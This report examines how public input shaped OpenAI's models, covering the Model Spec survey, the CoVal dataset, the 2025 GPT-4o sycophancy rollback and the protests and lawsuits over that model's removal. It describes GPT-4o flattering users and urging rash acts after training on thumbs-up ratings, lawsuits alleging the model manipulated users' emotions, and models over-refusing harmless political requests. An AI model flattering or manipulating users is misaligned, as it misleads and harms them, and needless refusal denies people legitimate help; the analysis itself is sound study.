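OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into changes to the Spec. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the cases where participants and the ranker disagreed, and proposed new wording. The ranker then ranked the answers again using the new wording, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought its rankings closer to the participants' rankings. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported each proposal, contradicted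 it or did not address it.

The researcher noticed things that the automated process missed. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the chatbot to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent. But a researcher cannot read hundreds of thousands of rankings, and OpenAI expects relying on one to work less well as it surveys more people. The automated process can handle that volume, but it selects wording that brings one ranker, GPT-5 Thinking, closer to the public's rankings, and the same wording might affect another model differently. OpenAI also worries that people may not see the automated process as legitimate, because its steps are harder to interpret.

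OpenAI sorted the proposals into clarifications, where participants wanted what OpenAI already intended but had worded loosely in the Spec, and changes of principle, where they wanted something else. The higher a rule stood in the Spec's hierarchy, the less willing OpenAI was to adopt a proposal about it.

Each rule in the Model Spec has a level of authority. Guidelines have the lowest level, and a user can override them without mentioning them. For example, asking the chatbot to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly allows it to swear. Nobody outside OpenAI can override the rules at the highest level, which are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on helping with a catastrophic attack. OpenAI has good reason to be careful with these rules, because a mistake in them affects everyone. But since users can already change low-level behaviour by asking, public input could make the most difference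 to the rules they cannot change, and OpenAI was least likely to alter those in response.

Two of the main areas of disagreement were the rules on erotica and on political manipulation. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists both among the top-level rules in the February 2025 Spec.

OpenAI's internal reviewers made the final decisions. They weighed participants' preferences against safety policy, changes the company was already planning, and risks that the survey could not reveal. Participants did not see the final proposals, so they could not say whether OpenAI had understood their views. Asking them would have been feasible, since 685 of the original participants came back to rank more answers for the study that Hitzig and colleagues published the following January.

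### What OpenAI adopted

| Proposal | OpenAI's decision in August 2025 | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is acceptable on any political subject | Adopted as a clarification | In the Spec by October 2025 |
| Allow political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted, because of the risk of mass targeting | Still forbidden in October 2025 |
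| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Postponed until OpenAI had better safeguards | Announced in October 2025, but without a launch date in September 2026 |

OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) gives the political rule before and after the change. The old wording allowed "general persuasive political content" unless it exploited the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new wording keeps that restriction but allows any political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience", whichever politician, party or campaign it concerns. The Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October contains the new wording.

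OpenAI classified this edit as one that did not change the intended behaviour. Under either version, a user could get a speech supporting a candidate. The edit could still help people if a model had applied the old rule too strictly. A comic poem about a named politician, for instance, is not obviously "persuasive", so a cautious model might have refused to write it. The new wording makes that mistake less likely.

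OpenAI adopted other suggestions as well. Its *Model Release Notes* credit the Collective Alignment process with several improvements in the Spec update of 12 September 2025, but do not list them. Two passages in the October version fit the survey's findings and might have come from it. One is an example in which the chatbot helps a user criticise "conversion therapy", with a comment that pseudo-scientific practices can be critiqued. The other is an instruction to respond supportively to indirect signs of suicidal intent, as when someone who has lost their job and cannot pay the rent asks where to buy rope. But OpenAI also expanded its guidance on mental health that October, so the passage on suicide may instead have come from that work.

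### Why OpenAI rejected tailored political content

Many participants wanted the chatbot to tailor political content to a particular reader. OpenAI refused because the same ability would let someone target voters individually and on a large scale. The October 2025 Spec gives the example of a 41-year-old father who plans to vote for Candidate X and asks the chatbot to change his mind. The chatbot should offer him general arguments for the other candidate and information on subjects he cares about, but it should not tailor persuasion to him. OpenAI says that if it did, anyone could get around the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate.

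This is a strong argument, and participants had little chance to consider it. Suppose a tailored letter wins over one more reader in every 200 than a general letter does. A participant comparing the two would see a slightly more persuasive letter, but a campaign that sent 2 million of them would gain 10,000 votes. OpenAI says its study measured individual preferences on specific prompts and did not necessarily account for social effects like these.

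The survey therefore does not show that the public wants mass political targeting, or that it would accept OpenAI's reasons for forbidding it. OpenAI could have explained the risk to half of the participants before they ranked the answers. If support had fallen sharply in that half, the company would have had a public mandate for its rule. Otherwise, it would at least have known that it was overruling people who understood the danger.

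### Whether the political wording reached a model

The adopted wording is evidence for the third link in the chain, a changed decision. Evidence for the next links is much harder to find.

OpenAI said in March 2026 that it usually writes the Spec to describe how its models behave now or will behave up to three months ahead, so they may not yet follow a new rule when it appears. It also released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI reports that newer models comply with the Spec better than older ones, although a small part of the improvement comes from judging old models by newer rules. OpenAI gives these results for whole sections of the Spec and has not published one for the clause about broad audiences.

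Testing the clause would be fairly easy. A researcher could write a few hundred requests for political speeches, slogans and poems aimed at nobody in particular, and compare how often models from before and after September 2025 refused them. When OpenAI removed GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, it left the model available to software developers, so an outsider could still have tested the older model.

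The result would be harder to interpret because, in the same September update, OpenAI also changed how its models should refuse requests in general, asking them to give as much safe help as they can instead of just saying no. That change alone could reduce refusals of political requests. To isolate the clause's effect, OpenAI would have to train two versions of a model that differed only in that wording, as Anthropic did with its two constitutions.

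It is also uncertain whether the wording lasted. OpenAI's notes on the Spec updates of December 2025 and August 2026 discuss teenagers, false premises and other subjects, but not the political rule. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to the release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the update adjusts some default behaviour and drops most of the detailed guidance on style. The note does not explain what happened to the clause about broad audiences. Even if a reorganisation keeps the substance of a rule, it can make the public's contribution harder to trace, as happened when Anthropic replaced the list that contained its disability principle.

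### What happened to adult content

A large share of participants wanted the chatbot to write erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI was already considering. The October 2025 Spec says that many users and developers had supported a "grown-up mode" after the first version came out in May 2024, and that the company was exploring how to offer one. According to OwnYourAI, OpenAI did not adopt the change in August 2025 because it needed more research and product work to do so responsibly.

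Less than two months later, OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica. Critics included the billionaire Mark Cuban and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the policy to the way society treats R-rated films. Fortune (2025) adds that he promised adults more freedom but said that OpenAI would put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom.

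OpenAI was also under pressure from regulators. eWeek's *OpenAI Eases Rules* describes a plan to give verified adults more latitude and teenagers stronger protection. At the time, the US Federal Trade Commission was asking chatbot companies how they protected minors, and state attorneys general were threatening to act.

The Spec's structure suited such a plan. OpenAI had split the top level of authority in September, and the October version puts the rule on erotica one level below the top, where the company can vary rules by a user's age. The rule against political manipulation is at the top level and applies to everyone.

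By September 2026, the adult mode had been postponed several times and had no launch date, and ChatGPT still applied its old restrictions to requests for erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The Brazilian newspaper says that the project faced a series of challenges and that OpenAI had made it conditional on checking users' ages and keeping minors out. It is not clear which obstacle was decisive.

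The survey probably had little to do with the announcement or the delay. Participants had favoured a policy that OpenAI was already exploring, and they had not considered the main difficulty. One sample prompt, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, asks for an explicit novella about honeymooners in Santorini. Someone ranking four versions of that story cannot tell whether the user who requested it is an adult or a child. OpenAI lists among the study's limitations that people judged erotica without weighing children's safety or the risk of emotional reliance on a chatbot.

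### Asking people for their criteria

A ranking shows which answer people preferred but not why. In January 2026, Hitzig and colleagues from the same research team published CoVal, a dataset of the criteria that participants had rated and written during the survey. They wanted people to be able to inspect and debate the values behind the rankings.

After ranking the four answers to a prompt, participants saw six ready-made criteria, such as "warn the user about the legal risks". They rated each from −10 (the chatbot should avoid this) to +10 (the chatbot should do this). They could then add and rate their own criteria, which other participants did not see. The researchers used language models to remove unclear, contradictory and irrelevant entries, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

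The criteria are only partly crowd-written, although the researchers describe them that way. If every prompt kept its six ready-made criteria, these make up about 5,900, or nearly 40 per cent, of the total. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made criteria may have influenced what people thought to add.

The full dataset keeps criteria that contradict each other. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. Participants on average approved of avoiding religious commentary unless the user asked for it, but also of including relevant Islamic context. A shorter version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt that are supposed to be compatible. For this prompt, it leaves out both conflicting criteria. CoVal-core is easier to use as a result, but Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects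 the dominant views in the sample.

To score an answer with the full version, the researchers add up the criteria that it satisfies. Each criterion counts for its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it:

weight = average rating × (number of raters)^¼

They then divide the total by the highest score an answer could get. The fourth root gives slightly more weight to criteria that more people rated. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 has the same weight, 10 × 1 = 10. This weighting protects unusual concerns that the researchers did not anticipate, but it also gives a lot of influence to anyone who uses the top of the scale.

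### How well the criteria predicted preferences

The researchers tested the scores on new answers to 140 of the prompts. The 685 returning participants and 297 new ones, who came from 31 countries, each ranked three answers per prompt. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the one with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

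People disagree with each other, which limits how well any single score can predict individual preferences. If 65 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, a score that favours A matches the majority but wrongly predicts the preferences of the other 35. Hitzig and colleagues therefore also compared the scores with the group's combined ranking, and the two agreed on about three-quarters of the pairs. The predictions were more accurate when the gap between two scores was large.

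The scores did less well on the survey's original answers, where they matched the group's ranking on 61 per cent of pairs with the full criteria and 58 per cent with the core ones. The Model Spec Ranker had agreed with participants about 80 per cent of the time. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but if they are roughly comparable, a model applying OpenAI's document predicted people's rankings better than the criteria they had rated and written themselves. The Spec is unlikely to describe participants' values better than they do. The gap may be partly because adding up criteria is a crude way to judge an answer. GPT-5 Thinking may also have learned people's tastes in training and relied on them as well as on the Spec.

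### What CoVal showed about OpenAI's models

Hitzig and colleagues used the criteria to score five models: the chat and thinking versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and an internal version of GPT-5 that complies with harmful requests more often. All five scored well above 50 per cent, so a typical answer met at least two of the four core criteria. The thinking models scored higher than the chat models, and the internal version scored lowest.

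GPT-5 came out before the September 2025 Spec update and GPT-5.2 after it, so comparing them might have shown whether the public's suggestions had affected the models. But the researchers do not report separate results for the political prompts. They also had no reason to expect the effect of one clause to be visible in the overall scores, because so much else had changed between the two models.

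One example in the post is a reason to treat the scores with caution. A parent asks for help in talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One of the four core criteria asks for a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another asks the chatbot to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These two criteria are in tension, although the core criteria are meant to be compatible. GPT-5-Chat got credit for both, but its answer did not really affirm same-sex relationships. It encouraged kindness and respect and left a blank for the family's belief. GPT-5-Thinking also got credit for both, although one of its sample scripts, for religious families, told the child that sex is for marriage between a man and a woman.

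GPT-5-Thinking met all four criteria and GPT-5-Chat met only two. The two it missed were telling the parent to express unconditional love and providing a short script. Because the criteria are written out, a reader can see where the scoring went wrong, or object to a criterion and recalculate the result without it, which a single figure for agreement with the Spec would not allow.

Hitzig and colleagues call CoVal primarily "a diagnostic and research tool" and do not report that OpenAI used it to train a model for public use. They suggest controlled training experiments, but warn that a model trained to raise its score could learn to write long answers that meet the criteria only superficially. It could also absorb the biases of the roughly 1,000 people who supplied the criteria.

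## Changes to ChatGPT after user protest in 2025

User complaints changed ChatGPT twice in 2025, each time within days, whereas nobody has shown that OpenAI's survey that year changed how it behaves. Both changes involved GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025. In April, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model flatter people. In August, it removed the model, then restored it for paying customers after users protested.

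### How ratings helped make GPT-4o flattering

OpenAI periodically retrains the models in ChatGPT to adjust their personality and helpfulness. During reinforcement learning, it scores the model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

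Thumbs-down ratings are useful because they usually mean that something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal from user ratings, together with the update's other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

In an invented example, a user asks about a weak business plan, and the model can answer honestly or flatter the user. The main signal scores the honest answer higher, but the flattering one gets better ratings.

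| | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the main signal | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Score from users' ratings | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Total if ratings count for 20% | **0.82** | 0.72 |
| Total if ratings count for 50% | 0.70 | **0.75** |

The flattering answer scores higher once ratings make up more than 40 per cent of the total score. Near that point, a small change in how much ratings count can change which answer the model learns to give.

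A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, saying that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Someone may enjoy one compliment but stop trusting a chatbot that praises everything, and a rating of a single answer cannot capture that loss of trust. The later account was more cautious, saying that each change in the update may have played a part. It did not report training a version without the ratings, so they are a likely but unproven contributor.

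The thumb ratings were a form of participation, though few users would have called them that. Like the people in Sloane and colleagues' example who label traffic lights to prove they are human, users supplied training data while doing something else. Their input reached a deployed model, although nobody had decided that ChatGPT should flatter people. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged flattery at the time but did not prevent it.

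### What testers noticed

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the model's behaviour generally had good results. A small number of users also tried the update in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and several were concerned about its tone and style. But OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for flattery, and it did not require models to pass a test for flattery before release.

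OpenAI released the update because users had responded positively, and later called the decision "the wrong call". Its A/B tests counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other measures. A model trained partly to get good ratings would tend to do well on such a test even if it earned them through flattery. The testers' unease was better evidence because it did not depend on those ratings.

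### The April reversal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI spent two days monitoring usage and feedback, and by Sunday it saw that something was wrong. That night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

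This is strong evidence of influence, because OpenAI had wanted the update enough to overrule its own testers. OpenAI thanked "everyone who's spoken up about this", but it also considered usage data and its own staff's observations, and has not said whether it would have acted on these without the complaints.

OpenAI promised to test for flattery before releasing a model, and to let behavioural problems block a release even if the ratings were good. It also promised to tell users about changes more proactively. It was considering an early testing phase for volunteers, who might catch a fault sooner but would probably be keener on ChatGPT than most people.

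### Removing GPT-4o and bringing it back

Three months later, on 7 August, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT without advance notice. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, explained that the company wanted to replace a confusing menu of models by letting GPT-5 choose how to process each question. Many users disliked losing the choice. One wrote that they relied on GPT-4o for creative work, role-play and "emotional nuance", and that GPT-5 felt different enough to affect their ability to work.

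Sam Altman replied on Reddit the next day, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He said that ChatGPT Plus subscribers would get 4o back and that OpenAI would watch how much they used it. On 12 August, OpenAI made 4o available by default on every paid plan, but free users did not get it back. According to VentureBeat, the paid plans included Plus at $20 a month, Pro at $200 a month, and the plans for teams, companies and education. Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed the model again.

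OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with 15 days' notice. OpenAI (2026) said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day. It also said that feedback from the August protest had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were better at creative work and gave people more control over the chatbot's warmth and tone. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT a month after GPT-4o, so any lasting effect would have to be in the controls or in later models.

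The protesters disputed the figure of 0.1 per cent. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a petition in which they argued that ChatGPT had been switching people to GPT-5 automatically and that free users could not choose GPT-4o. If one user in 20 had a paid plan, 0.1 per cent of all users would be 2 per cent of those who could choose the model.

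A second wave of protest failed. About 30 people held a vigil outside OpenAI's headquarters on 28 February, and by October another petition had 23,930 signatures. The protesters reduced their demands over time, first asking OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o, then to stop substituting another model for it, then to publish its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and finally only to promise not to delete it. 量子位 reported that OpenAI had not responded. Software developers could still use some versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI has scheduled the last of the standard versions to shut down on 14 January 2027.

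| | April 2025 | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | GPT-4o had become flattering | OpenAI had removed GPT-4o without notice | OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o |
| Response | A partial fix about three days after the release began, then a full rollback | A promise the next day, and access on all paid plans within five days | No reversal |
| Who benefited | Everyone using GPT-4o in ChatGPT | Paying customers | Nobody, though business and education customers could use it in customised chatbots until 3 April |

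The two successful protests produced much larger changes than the formal survey did, but the protesters' demands were easier to meet. In April, OpenAI still had the previous version, and in August it was already running GPT-4o for software developers. Restoring something that exists is much quicker than building something new, as the Red Cross staff in Mustang found when they needed a new survey.

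### The power to cancel a subscription

Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, linked OpenAI's August decision to restore the model to customers cancelling their subscriptions. OpenAI's explanation mentions feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" but not cancellations. The company restored the model only for paying users, which could reflect a wish to keep subscription revenue, to limit the cost of running an extra model, or both.

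Aid recipients usually can't apply this kind of pressure, because an aid agency gets its money from donors. If a family refuses its rations, the agency loses no income and may even save money. And if only one agency distributes food in the camp, the family can't switch to another. The word the Rohingya strikers wanted on their cards was still missing more than a year later. An agency could give recipients some of a customer's power by letting them choose between providers, or donors could tie part of the agency's funding to recipients' approval.

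Even customers may find it hard to leave. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts on X from nine days in August 2025. About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and 13 per cent described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some people saw their companion as inseparable from the model. One wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." A person who believes this can't move Rui to a competitor and can only get him back by putting pressure on OpenAI. Lai argues that this is why so few of the posts were about moving to another service.

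Losing the choice also seems to have turned private disappointment into a dispute about rights. Posts that used words such as "forced" were more than three times as likely as the rest to mention rights, consent or choice, though only 31 posts used such words.

### Loud users and affected users

Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, an average of about ten posts per account. Wu's sample has fewer than one account for every 100,000 of the 700 million people who were using ChatGPT each week in August 2025. Wu searched for the protesters' hashtag, so neither study can show how many users welcomed GPT-4o's removal. OpenAI apparently thought most people found the model's personality irritating. Search Engine Journal quotes the company's plan to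 make GPT-5 warmer "but not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o".

A small protest can reveal strong objections that a survey would miss. If 0.1 per cent of users chose GPT-4o each day, a random sample of 1,000 users would include about one of them. That person's answer would barely change the average, even if losing the model had upset them badly. 量子位 cites reports that some autistic users relied on GPT-4o to sort out their feelings and express themselves.

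People harmed by a model may be less likely to protest, or may even defend it. Around the time of GPT-5's launch, OpenAI admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise "signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Users in that state might be among its most devoted supporters. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites one researcher's warning that a model designed to be emotionally attuned can lead its users to oppose its removal. This danger is real, but it would be unfair to treat every defence of the model as a sign of delusion or dependency. A user whose business depended on GPT-4o, for example, had a good reason to complain, whatever they felt about the model.

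### When to respond quickly

OpenAI had strong reasons to act quickly in April. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, the update was encouraging some of them to act rashly, and the company had a better version ready. If the complaints had been wrong, OpenAI could have released the update again after more tests.

The August reversal is harder to judge. Removing GPT-4o without warning had disrupted people's work and upset those who used it for comfort, which was a good reason to bring it back. But OpenAI was also returning a model with a known fault to the people most attached to it, and the April episode had recently shown what can happen when a company gives people whatever they approve of in the moment. Altman said the attachment made him uneasy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*.

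OpenAI would have done better in August to restore the model until a fixed date and use that time to find out how the model's regular users were doing. It could have interviewed a random sample of them, including people who had not complained, and compared their wellbeing before and after they changed models. The results would have been a better basis for keeping or retiring GPT-4o than the number of people who still chose it. OpenAI did later give longer notice for some models, and in May 2026 it gave 30 days' notice to users of GPT-4.5 and 90 days' notice to users of o3.

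### Lawsuits by bereaved families

Bereaved families began suing OpenAI in August 2025. On 2 September, the company announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. By the end of the month, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had confirmed that ChatGPT could switch models in the middle of a conversation.

The change came after the first lawsuit, but the timing does not show that the lawsuit caused it. In its notes on a related update of 3 October, which trained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress, OpenAI said that mental health experts guided the work and did not mention a lawsuit. The company had also publicly admitted GPT-4o's failings, so it had reason to act whether or not anyone sued. However, a company that is being sued has an incentive not to credit the lawsuit, since doing so might look like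 an admission of fault. The families may have made OpenAI act sooner, but the public record does not show whether they did.

The change also undid some of what the August protesters had won. They had wanted GPT-4o back partly for emotional conversations, which ChatGPT might now route to another model.

Seven more lawsuits in November alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions. According to Small (2026), several wrongful death suits named the model by the time OpenAI retired it, although the company's announcement gave only low usage and improvements in newer models as reasons. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October 2026.

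People can sue without mass support or a subscription, so a lawsuit can give power to a family in which no one uses the product any longer. Refugees can rarely sue the UN agencies that register and feed them, because those agencies are generally immune from suit in national courts.

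## Surveys of participatory projects and the limits for general-purpose models

Amsterdam's Smart Check and the Red Cross tools are unusually well documented, so they may not be typical. Researchers have also studied larger numbers of projects by cataloguing them, reading papers about them or interviewing the people who ran them. These studies give a fairly good idea of the stages at which people take part, but provide very little information about what happens once a system is in use.

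### Where people took part in 131 projects

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) presents an online atlas of 131 participatory AI projects. To qualify, a project had to use AI and have a documented way for affected people, their representatives or frontline workers to influence decisions about it. Mushkani recorded the stages at which each project allowed this influence, and many projects are counted at more than one stage.

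| Stage | Projects | Share of the 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem formulation | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

People most often helped define the problem, oversee the system or judge its results, and seldom helped build or train the model. The workshops in Nepal that removed an input and the sessions in Pittsburgh where participants trained models of their own priorities are exceptions.

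The low counts for modelling don't necessarily mean that people had little influence. In Nepal, the Red Cross chose to work on the problem of unsuitable aid packages because recipients had complained about them, and those complaints probably shaped the tool more than removing ethnicity did. But early input is easily lost, because developers later make many choices that participants never see.

Mushkani warns that the atlas is not a census. Its entry rule excludes projects in which people had no say, so the atlas cannot be used to measure how common participation washing is. The rule also affects which kinds of participation the atlas contains, because an agency that held a consultation and ignored the answers would be unlikely to qualify. Mushkani classes 39 projects as community-led and 26 as co-design, but only six as public consultation.

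The searches relied mainly on English and German websites, and half of the projects are in North America or Europe. A farmers' group that discussed its crop-disease app in Swahili voice messages would probably not appear. The quality of the evidence also varies; Mushkani gave 98 projects the highest grade and 25 the lowest. The atlas is not fully independent of the humanitarian cases, since three of its records draw on Nesta's website and two on CDAC's.

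The atlas is least informative about the later links in the chain. Mushkani looked for signs that input had changed a decision, which is the third link, but none of the fields he describes records whether a system then behaved differently in use. The atlas gives an end year for only 29 projects, so it also provides little evidence of how long any change lasted.

### What people who run these projects report

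An older, less encouraging survey by Delgado and colleagues analysed 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods. All 80 projects let people help shape the user interface, but only eight let them influence the model, for example by choosing its inputs, its objective or the score at which it flags a case. Of the 68 projects that asked people for their preferences or values, 57 asked only once. Project leaders decided who took part in 74 of the 80. These figures date from 2023 and cover only published research, so they are a baseline rather than a description of current practice.

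None of the 80 projects let participants rule out AI. This is partly because the researchers searched for papers on designing AI systems, and a project that residents stopped at its first meeting would probably not have produced one. Still, the result is consistent with what happened in Amsterdam, where officials removed variables that welfare recipients objected to but rejected their advice to stop.

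Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 of the papers' authors, who wanted to give people more power but lacked the time and money. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was better than nothing.

*From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) helps explain why so few people influence the model. Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed 18 people who bring participants into machine-learning projects and turn their contributions into something developers can use. Most found model development the hardest stage to open to participants. Models need data in a fixed format, and some participants became frustrated when a conversation about their problems narrowed to what the format allowed. For example, a patient might say that a hospital's scheduling tool treats her unfairly because she has to find someone to look after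 her father before each visit. If the developers' data records age and distance but not caring duties, they can't use her comment without collecting new data.

Some interviewees doubted that people needed to take part in model development. "Once you have labelled data, you are most of the way there," one said. Another thought evaluation mattered more, because developers could quickly change a model in response to feedback. But choices made after the data is ready can have large effects. Smart Check's threshold of 0.56, for example, may be why the pilot investigated too many people.

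Interviewees also found it harder to involve people affected by a system than people who would use it. One said of a medical project, "We're nowhere near having patients participate in algorithm development." Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for projects that other researchers regarded as good examples of collaboration, so these difficulties are probably worse in other projects.

*Technologies in Humanitarian Settings* (Frost, 2022), a study for the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative, draws on a literature review and interviews with 20 people, mostly from aid organisations and technology providers. Interviewees described several designs that had changed because of what users said. One team added an audio option to a mobile cash service after learning that some recipients had trouble with digital tools. Another found out when people preferred to receive automated phone warnings about bad weather and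 designed the service around those times. Interviewees credited this work with the warning service's high uptake, but nobody had tested a version designed without it.

Agencies engaged communities less after introducing a technology. Frost's interviewees suggested this was because few funders required evidence of impact or asked what the community thought of the result. One interviewee said that design research sometimes showed that people didn't need a digital tool, but that the agency ignored this under pressure from donors or its own staff.

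Sixteen practitioners who had worked on digital health projects in crises gave a similar account in interviews in the first half of 2023. Patients and other affected people had some influence when teams tested prototypes, but seldom over which needs a project addressed. The evidence that the tools improved health was mostly anecdotal, and some tools lost their funding because of this. One team had registered its tool for a randomised trial to measure its effect, which made it harder to change the tool in response to feedback. A team could reduce this problem by running a trial in stages and changing the tool between them.

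The individual cases therefore seem typical in that organisations often record what people say and sometimes change a design, but rarely track the change once the system is in use. Nobody knows what share of projects reaches the fifth link. Some may have changed how a system treated people without anyone measuring it. The surveys also rely on documents and on the people who ran the projects, who have reason to describe their work favourably.

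### Who is affected by a general-purpose model

Pittsburgh's food-allocation algorithm affects a few hundred organisations and the families they feed. A general-purpose model might have a billion users, who ask it to write letters to tenants, summarise patients' records and mark pupils' homework. The tenants, patients and pupils are affected too, even if they never use the model. A developer can't list everyone the model affects in advance, because users keep finding new uses for it.

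A random sample of 1,000 people can measure the average opinion of a billion to within about 3 percentage points, as accurately as it would for a large city. But the average hides differences among many groups. If 10 million of the billion, or 1 per cent, spoke a particular language, the sample would include about ten of them. If five of those ten supported a rule, support among all speakers of the language could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

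A developer could recruit more people from that group, but it can't do this for every language, religion, disability and occupation. It has to choose which groups to study more closely, and that choice will influence the result before anyone answers a question. People who don't use the model are especially easy to miss, because the developer has no account or email address for them.

### Conflicting demands and personalisation

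People also want incompatible things from the same model. Suppose 60 per cent of a billion users want short answers to medical questions, and 40 per cent want every answer to recommend seeing a doctor. Whichever default the developer chooses, at least 400 million people will get answers they don't want. A compromise, such as a brief warning on some answers, might disappoint both groups. A hospital with its own chatbot has an easier choice, because it knows what its patients can safely do at home and how soon they can see a doctor.

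Choosing only rules that nearly everyone accepts does not settle disputes between groups. Anthropic's constitution based on public votes, for example, left out statements on which opinion groups disagreed.

Personalisation is a better answer for matters that mainly concern the user, such as tone, length and humour. If people can choose between short medical answers and more cautious ones, both groups can have what they want. After the GPT-4o protest, OpenAI gave people more control over ChatGPT's warmth and tone.

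The default still matters, because many people never change their settings. If only one in ten of the 400 million dissatisfied users changed theirs, 360 million would still get the answers they disliked. The developer also decides which settings exist, so a user who wants one that isn't offered is in much the same position as the parents in San Francisco who could rank only existing schools.

Personalisation also gives control to the person using the model, who may not be the person most affected by its output. A landlord could set a chatbot to a blunt style and ask it for a harsh letter pressing a tenant to move out. The tenant who receives the letter has no control over those settings. Tailored political persuasion raises the same problem on a larger scale.

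Users may also choose something that is bad for them. People liked the flattering version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's tests, and some would probably have switched flattery on if they could. Personalisation therefore means that fewer questions need a collective answer, but some of the hardest still do.

### Moving participation closer to use

*Participation in the age of foundation models*, by Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, argues that a "participatory ceiling" limits how much people can achieve by trying to shape a general-purpose model directly. The companies that control these models have little incentive to share decisions with communities. The models are also meant to work everywhere, whereas people know most about their own situation. A teacher could say a lot about the risks of a tutoring chatbot in her classroom, but she would have much less to go on if a developer asked her whether "being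 respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions".

Anthropic's vote and OpenAI's public survey on its Model Spec both asked people for judgements outside the settings where they would encounter the model, and participants did not have to live with the consequences of those judgements.

Suresh and colleagues propose adding a layer, the "subfloor", between the base model and its local uses. It would cover one domain, such as health care or journalism. Nonprofits, local governments, unions or community groups would own it. They could collect data, adapt a model, test it and set rules that many local projects share.

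One of their examples is software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients:

1. A company supplies a base model that recognises speech in general.
2. Patient organisations record people whose dialects or accents the model handles badly, and list the errors that could do the most harm. They use the pooled recordings to adapt a shared model and check it for those errors.
3. Staff and patients at each clinic decide whether they want the software at all. If they do, they test it on local cases and let individual patients opt out.

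Without the middle step, every clinic would have to collect its own recordings, and most would have too few from speakers of less common dialects. Organising by domain could also give people more bargaining power with the company that makes the base model. For instance, a single journalist can do little about the use of their articles as training data, but a union could negotiate a licence and payment for all its members.

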